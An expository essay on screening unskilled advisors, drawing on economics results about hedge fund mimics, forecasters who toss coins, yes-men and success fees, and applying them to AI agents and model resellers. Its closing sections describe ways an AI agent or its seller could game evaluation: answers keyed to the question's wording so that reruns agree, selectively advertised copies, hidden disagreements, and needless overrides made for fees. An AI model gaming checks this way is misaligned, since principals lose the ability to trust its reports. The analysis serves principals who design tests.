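Sellers also charge for how much a model reasons before it answers, and a reseller may run the right model at a lower reasoning setting than the buyer paid for. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (Zhang, Zhang and Liu, 2026) presents a test that compares a service with itself, so the buyer doesn't need a trusted copy of the model.

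The buyer sends the same problem twice, once at the setting they pay for and once at a low setting, in random order. A program marks both answers. If the reseller treats the two requests alike, each answer is equally likely to be the better one. If the higher setting consistently produces the better answer, the reseller must be treating it differently.

The test turns the wins and losses into a score that starts at 1. If the requests get the same treatment, the score's expected value stays at 1 however long the test runs, so it has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The buyer can therefore stop and certify the service as soon as the score reaches 20. Seven wins in a row bring it to about 32.

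In trials with a known answer, the test certified every honest service and only 3.7% of those that had secretly lowered the setting. Zhang, Zhang and Liu then ran 89 tests on seven commercial resellers. The resellers failed 20 tests, and six of the seven failed at least one. In nine failures, the paid setting delivered too little. In the other eleven, the reseller seemed to be running low-setting requests at a higher setting, which can also cost the buyer money if they pay by the amount of text generated.

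The test works only if the higher setting gives better answers. Gemini 3 Flash's advantage at the higher setting varied between 7 and 26 percentage points on four dates about two weeks apart, so an honest service could fail on a day when the gap is small. The researchers could test 20 of 27 models. A single test of Claude Fable 5.2 would have cost more than $10. For the other six, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5, they found no type of problem on which the higher setting was reliably better. On such problems, a buyer could not tell whether a reseller had supplied the higher setting, but would also have little reason to pay for it.

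## Can a track record or a contract screen out an advisor that knows nothing?

The tests in the previous section require access to the agent. Someone who hires a fund manager or an outside expert often has only the advisor's past results and a contract that ties pay to future results. Economists have shown that in some important cases these give very little protection, because an advisor that knows nothing can match a skilled one's record for years, or profit from any contract that a skilled one would accept.

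### Ten good years without skill

Foster and Young (2007), in *The Hedge Fund Game*, show how a manager with no skill can imitate a successful one. Hedge funds make this easy because many of them report only their gains and losses, not what they hold. Suppose a manager has $100 of investors' money in a safe asset and wants to report a return 10% higher than the asset's:

1. The manager sells options that will pay their buyers $110 in total if an unlikely event happens, such as a sharp fall in share prices. The event has a probability of 1/11, so a fair price for the options is $10.
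2. The manager adds the $10 to the fund. It now holds $110, enough to pay the buyers in full.
3. If the event doesn't happen, the fund keeps the $110. If it does, the fund pays out everything and has nothing left.

On average the bet adds nothing, since 10/11 × 110 is 100. But the chance of winning it ten years in a row is (10/11)^10, or 38.6%. A manager who does so will have beaten the benchmark by 10% every year. A regression on those annual returns would show a large alpha with no noise, because the risk doesn't appear in the returns until the fund fails.

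Suppose 10 of 100 managers can really beat the benchmark by 10% every year, and the other 90 mimic them with this bet. After ten years, the 10 skilled managers and about 35 of the mimics have identical records. An investor who picks one of these 45 has about a 22% chance of getting a skilled manager.

Foster and Young prove a general version. Let *x_t* be the factor by which a skilled manager beats the benchmark in year *t* (1.10 in the example). A mimic can produce the same sequence of returns with a probability of at least:

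1 / (*x*₁ × *x*₂ × … × *x_T*)

The mimic doesn't need to know how the skilled manager earns these returns. The mimic's expected fees are also at least as large a share of the fund's expected value as the skilled manager's are.

Foster and Young describe a $100 million fund that charges 2% of its value each year plus 20% of any return above the safe asset's 5%. Over ten years, a skilled manager who beats that asset by 10% a year collects more than $80 million in fees, while a mimic can expect more than $40 million. The mimic's investors can expect to end up with about $104 million after fees, compared with $163 million if they had held the safe asset themselves.

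Some mimics may be honest managers who believe they have outsmarted the market when they have only been lucky with a risky strategy. Their investors face the same losses as they would with a dishonest manager.

### Bonuses, clawbacks and penalties

Under a common pay rule called the high-water mark, investors pay a manager a bonus only when the fund is worth more than ever before. This rule doesn't keep mimics out, because a mimic's fund reaches a new high every year until it fails.

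Postponing the bonus helps more, but not enough. Suppose the manager in the example receives the 20% only at the end of the ten years. If the fund survives, it will have grown to about $352 million and the bonus will be $43.3 million. The mimic has a 38.6% chance of getting this, so the expected bonus is $16.7 million, on top of the annual fees. (Foster and Young's draft gives $43.3 million as the expected bonus, which seems to leave out the chance of failure.) The trick is still very profitable because it costs almost nothing.

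Requiring managers to put their own money into the fund would not screen out the mimic either. The bet is fair, so on average the mimic loses nothing on that money and still collects fees on everyone else's.

Requiring the manager to forfeit a deposit if the fund fails doesn't screen out mimics, because any fee high enough to attract a skilled manager also attracts a mimic. Suppose the deposit is $10 million. A skilled manager could instead invest that money privately and, relative to the safe asset, turn it into $25.9 million over the ten years, so they will accept the contract only if the fee exceeds $15.9 million. A mimic has a 38.6% chance of earning the fee and a 61.4% chance of losing the deposit. At a fee of $15.9 million, the mimic's expected gain and expected loss are both $6.1 million, so any higher fee gives the mimic an expected profit.

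This argument assumes that mimics care only about their average earnings. A mimic who fears ruin might stay away, but could also spread the risk by running several funds with separate bets. The argument also assumes that skilled managers can earn the same returns on their own money. A consultant who advises shops on how much inventory to order, but doesn't own a shop, can't profit from that skill without clients, so a deposit might work better for screening such consultants.

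The published version, *Gaming performance fees by portfolio managers* (2010), extends the argument to clawbacks, which take back earlier bonuses after a loss. It concludes that no pay scheme can separate skilled from unskilled managers based on their past returns alone. Postponed bonuses and clawbacks would work only if investors could also see the managers' positions and strategies. An investor who saw that a fund had sold $110 of options against $110 of assets would know at once where its steady returns came from. But a mimic could disguise the bet with more complicated trades, so the investor would also have to understand the positions.

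A contract may still discourage this kind of gambling by managers who have skill. *Rewarding Trading Skills without Inducing Gambling* studies managers who give up good investments to take hidden risks that make them look more skilled for a while. It proposes a long-term contract in which payment dates depend on the manager's cumulative performance.

### Forecasters who toss a coin

Foster and Young's mimic needs a market in which to place bets. Olszewski and Sandroni (2007), in *Contracts and uncertainty*, prove a similar result for forecasters, who need only choose what to say. A principal wants to know the probability of an event. An expert names a probability in advance, and a contract sets the payment for each combination of forecast and outcome. These are payments to the expert under one of their example contracts, in dollars:

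| Forecast | Event happens | Event doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.40 | +1.10 |
| 25% | −0.84 | +1.16 |
| 75% | +1.16 | −0.84 |
| 100% | +1.10 | −0.40 |

An expert who knows and reports the true probability can expect to earn at least $0.10, whatever that probability is. If it is 25%, for example, the expected payment is 0.25 × (−0.84) + 0.75 × 1.16, or $0.66.

No single forecast is safe for an expert who knows nothing. For example, answering 25% loses money on average if the event is likely. But the expert can toss a coin and answer 0% for heads and 100% for tails. If the event happens, the payment is −$0.40 or +$1.10 with equal probability, an average of $0.35. The average is the same if the event doesn't happen, so the expert expects a profit without knowing anything about the event.

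Olszewski and Sandroni prove that if an informed expert would accept a contract, an expert who knows nothing can also expect to profit from it by choosing forecasts at random in the right proportions. They treat the forecast as a game between the expert and Nature, which picks the true probability. An expert who knew that probability would profit by reporting it. By the minmax theorem, some random mixture of forecasts therefore earns an expected profit whatever Nature picks. The result also holds for forecasts of a sequence of events of any length, as long as the contract limits the size of the payments.

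The result is striking because most of its assumptions favour the principal. Informed experts always tell the truth, and the principal is willing to pay them a lot. The uninformed expert has no idea of the event's probabilities and accepts a contract only if it is profitable on average even in the worst case, which should make them easy to deter. The coin removes this uncertainty because the expert knows its odds without knowing those of the event.

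One assumption does make screening harder for the principal. It requires that an informed expert be willing to accept the contract whatever the true probability is. Suppose the principal already has a default forecast of 50% and pays only for forecasts that beat it. An expert who knows that the true probability is 50% can't beat the default, so the contract must also pay something for matching it. An expert who knows nothing can then repeat the default and collect that payment, much as a closet index fund collects its fee.

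### Screening for valuable experts

*Only Valuable Experts Can Be Valued* (Babaioff, Blumrosen and colleagues, 2011) avoids the impossibility result by dropping this assumption. In their view, someone who knows the true probability is a valuable expert only if that knowledge helps the principal decide. A principal who tries to attract only valuable experts can screen out the uninformed.

For example, suppose the principal's default forecast is 50%, and an informed expert always knows the true probability to be either 10% or 90%. The contract pays the expert $1 if the outcome they forecast as more likely occurs, and charges them $3 if it doesn't. An informed expert expects to earn 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 3, or $0.60. Someone who chooses between the two forecasts by tossing a coin expects to lose $1, and any other way of randomizing between them also has an expected loss in the worst case.

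Someone who knew the true probability was 50% would also expect to lose $1 and would refuse the contract. Olszewski and Sandroni's assumption rules it out for that reason, but this principal loses nothing by turning such a person away. Babaioff and colleagues' exact conditions concern the convexity of the set of probabilities an expert might report. In the example, the set isn't convex because it contains 10% and 90% but not the values between them.

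When the default is sometimes right, this kind of contract pays nothing to an expert who can reliably confirm it, even though that would keep the principal from departing from the default by mistake. The contract also screens out uninformed experts only if they know they are uninformed. An overconfident one would accept it and lose money, and the principal would get bad advice.

Other models make screening possible by changing what experts know or can learn. Whitmeyer and Zhang (2023), in *Redeeming Falsifiability?*, consider an expert who knows the best current beliefs about how the data arise, but not the truth, and can do further research. Payments based on how well the expert's theory performs can separate experts from non-experts in this setting. In *Contracting Experts With Unknown Cost Structures*, Braverman and Oshri (2014) assume that experts start from the same public estimate and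 can improve it at different costs. They combine an auction with payments for accuracy. The best expert gets the job, and the principal does as well as if the second-best expert were already on staff.

### Comparing two experts

A principal with two experts can pay each according to how much better they do than the other. Barreras and Riascos (2016), in *Screening of Informed and Uninformed Experts*, propose paying each expert:

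rival's Brier score − own Brier score + *ε*

Lower Brier scores are better, and *ε* is a small fixed bonus. If the true probability is *p*, forecasting *q* instead of *p* raises the expected Brier score by (*q* − *p*)². An informed expert who reports *p* therefore never expects a worse score than the rival's, and expects a payoff of at least *ε*.

Suppose an uninformed expert thinks the true probability could be 20% or 80%. Any forecast is at least 30 percentage points from one of these, so in the worst case the expert's expected score is at least 0.09 worse than an informed rival's. With a bonus of 0.02, the expert expects to lose at least 0.07 in that case and, if cautious enough, will refuse the contract. Tossing a coin to choose the forecast doesn't help, because random variation only increases the average squared error.

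Economists disagree about how much comparing experts can achieve. As Barreras and Riascos recount, Al-Najjar and Weinstein showed in 2008 that a comparison can pick out the informed expert with high probability if the principal knows one of the experts is informed. That same year, Feinberg and Stewart designed a test that uninformed experts cannot pass if the forecasts are of certain types. But Olszewski and Sandroni showed in 2009 that two uninformed experts can independently pass a comparative test, even if the principal has unlimited data.

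The contract that Barreras and Riascos present as the conclusion of this debate works only if an uninformed expert fears that the rival may be informed. Two uninformed experts who give the same forecast get the same score, so both collect the bonus. The right size of the bonus also depends on which probabilities the uninformed expert considers plausible, so no single contract works for every pair. Comparing experts is therefore most useful when the principal has good reason to believe that at least one is informed.

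### Advisors who trade to look busy

Even a contract with a capable advisor can distort the advice. *Noise Trading, Delegated Portfolio Management, and Economic Welfare* (Dow and Gorton, 1994) describes fund managers who sometimes find no profitable trades. The best decision is then to do nothing, but the client can't tell whether a manager searched and found nothing or never searched.

A contract that rewards managers for not trading may attract incompetent ones or encourage good ones to stop looking for good trades. Clients also can't punish managers much for trades that turn out badly, because managers have limited liability. The best contract available may therefore lead a manager without a good idea to trade anyway and hope to get lucky. Dow and Gorton offer this as a possible reason for heavy trading on the New York Stock Exchange. Turnover there was 48% in 1992, and it was higher when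 institutions owned more of the shares.

In the model, the client's loss can benefit other people, because these uninformed trades make it cheaper for them to insure themselves against risk in the market. They then trade more, so informed managers can profit from investing larger amounts. In some cases everyone ends up better off.

### Advisors who repeat their principal's opinion

Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, describes the opposite distortion, which arises when a firm has no objective measure of performance and relies on a supervisor's judgment. The blog post *Why Yes Men* explains the basic model. A boss wants to estimate a number, such as the best setting for a machine, and has a rough idea of it. An employee can get a better estimate by working harder. If nobody will ever learn the true number, the boss can judge the employee only by how close the employee's estimate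 is to the boss's own.

This encourages work, since a careful estimate will usually be closer to the boss's than a careless one. But it also encourages the employee to find out what the boss thinks. If the employee's research points to 100 but they learn that the boss believes 80, they are paid most for reporting 80. The boss then receives a report that looks like independent confirmation but contains no new information.

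Prendergast concludes that firms may do better without incentive pay if they want honest reports. Ewerhart and Schmitz, in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, show instead that a suitably designed contract can secure both effort and honesty. *Why Yes Men* objects that bosses in Prendergast's model should hide their opinions until the employee has reported, whereas real bosses of yes men usually make their opinions clear. The post suggests that these bosses are judged by whether their subordinates agree with them.

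The two distortions push the departure rate in opposite directions. Suppose an advisor has useful information in 20% of cases and gains $10 in each by departing from the default. The default here is also the principal's own opinion. In the other 80% of cases, any departure loses $1 on average because of trading costs.

| | Departure rate | Gain on departures | Benefit per case |
|---|---|---|---|
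| Departs only when informed | 0.20 | $10.00 | $2.00 |
| Always departs, to look active | 1.00 | $1.20 | $1.20 |
| Hides three in four disagreements | 0.05 | $10.00 | $0.50 |

The third advisor looks excellent whenever it disagrees, but the principal never learns of the good advice it held back. The table may even overstate this advisor's value. If its pay falls as its answers get further from the principal's, it will have the strongest incentive to hide its largest disagreements, which may be the most valuable ones.

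The advisor that always departs from the default is easier to recognise, since its departures are frequent and gain little on average. Dow and Gorton see contract design for fund managers as largely a matter of making it easier to tell a manager who has good reason not to trade from one who is simply idle. The balanced test from the previous section does this for an AI advisor, because an idle advisor leaves the default unchanged even where it fails.

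### Paying only for changed decisions

Advice is valuable only if it might change a decision, so an advisor could charge only when it does. Eső and Szentes (2004), in *The Price of Advice*, find that in some cases this is the most profitable contract for a consultant. In their model, a client is considering a project with a known cost and has a private estimate of its value. The consultant can give the client information that reveals the true value, but doesn't know whether it will make the project look better or worse to the client. The consultant can see whether the client goes ahead.

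The consultant offers a menu of fees, and the client chooses one before hearing the advice. One of Eső and Szentes's numerical examples fits a company that can buy another firm for $50 million. Suppose the company's estimate of the firm's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to $100 million, and the true value is within $20 million of the estimate. Their formulas then give these fees:

| Company's estimate | Plan without advice | Fee if it buys | Fee if it doesn't |
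|---|---|---|---|
| $45 million | Don't buy | $5.6 million | $0.6 million |
| $55 million | Buy | $0.6 million | $5.6 million |

Either company pays $5 million more if the advice changes its plan. A company whose estimate is below $40 million or above $60 million gets little or nothing from the advice, because the information is unlikely to change its plan. In this example, such a company effectively goes without advice.

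The consultant earns as much from the best menu of contracts as it would if it could see exactly how the advice changed the client's estimate. Esö and Szentes (2007), the published version, extends this result to consultants who partly understand the effect. It compares the contracts to the success fees that merger advisors often receive when a deal goes through.

However, the fee distorts the decision. The company with the $45 million estimate should buy if the firm turns out to be worth more than $50 million. Because buying costs it an extra $5 million in fees, it will buy only if the firm is worth at least $55 million. It therefore misses some good purchases, and its chance of changing its mind falls from 37.5% to 25%. The fee will also lead the company with the $55 million estimate to make some bad purchases.

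A consultant who could slant the advice would cause a worse distortion. Eső and Szentes rule this out by assuming that consultants can withhold information but can't alter it. Because the fee depends on what the client does, not on how the decision turns out, such a consultant would earn an extra $5 million by changing the client's mind, whether or not the change was an improvement. The consultant could also tell from the client's menu choice which way to slant the advice.

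Paying an advisor for each decision it changes rewards frequent overrides, whether or not they improve outcomes. An advisor paid $5 per override could earn $2,500 by overriding a good default at random in 500 of 1,000 cases. Paying it a share of the measured gain would remove this incentive, but could still reward an advisor that knows nothing if its overrides bring many small gains and a rare, very large loss.

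### Advisors that can be copied and rerun

A principal who hires a person sees only one history and one set of answers, but software can be run many times on past or invented cases, which weakens some of the results above.

Foster and Young's mimic is safe from detection only while investors see nothing but past returns. If a trading agent made the same bet, a principal could test it on simulated years instead of waiting for the fund to fail. The agent's chance of surviving 50 independent years is (10/11)^50, or less than 1%. But the simulation must include the event the agent is betting against, because running 1,000 copies through the same ten calm years would produce the same perfect record 1,000 times.

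Copying can also help a dishonest seller. Foster and Young note that a manager can start a family of funds that appear to be separately managed, each making an independent bet. A seller of trading software could do this cheaply with 100 copies of the software. After ten years, about 39 would have perfect records, and the seller could advertise only those.

Reruns also make new tests of forecasters possible. According to Barreras and Riascos, the impossibility results for a single expert cover only tests that don't use counterfactual forecasts, those the expert would have made if earlier events had gone differently. Dekel and Feinberg designed a test based on such forecasts that only informed experts can pass. A principal can get these forecasts from an AI agent by giving it an altered history, whereas a human expert can't go back and forecast from a different past.

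Asking the same question several times would expose a forecaster that tosses a coin, because it would answer 0% on some runs and 100% on others. A seller could prevent this by making the random choice depend on the exact wording of the question, so that every rerun gives the same answer. The principal would then need to change an irrelevant detail in the question between runs.

Comparing two agents is less informative if both run on the same model, because they may give identical forecasts and both collect the bonus. The principal should choose agents that use different models or different sources of information.
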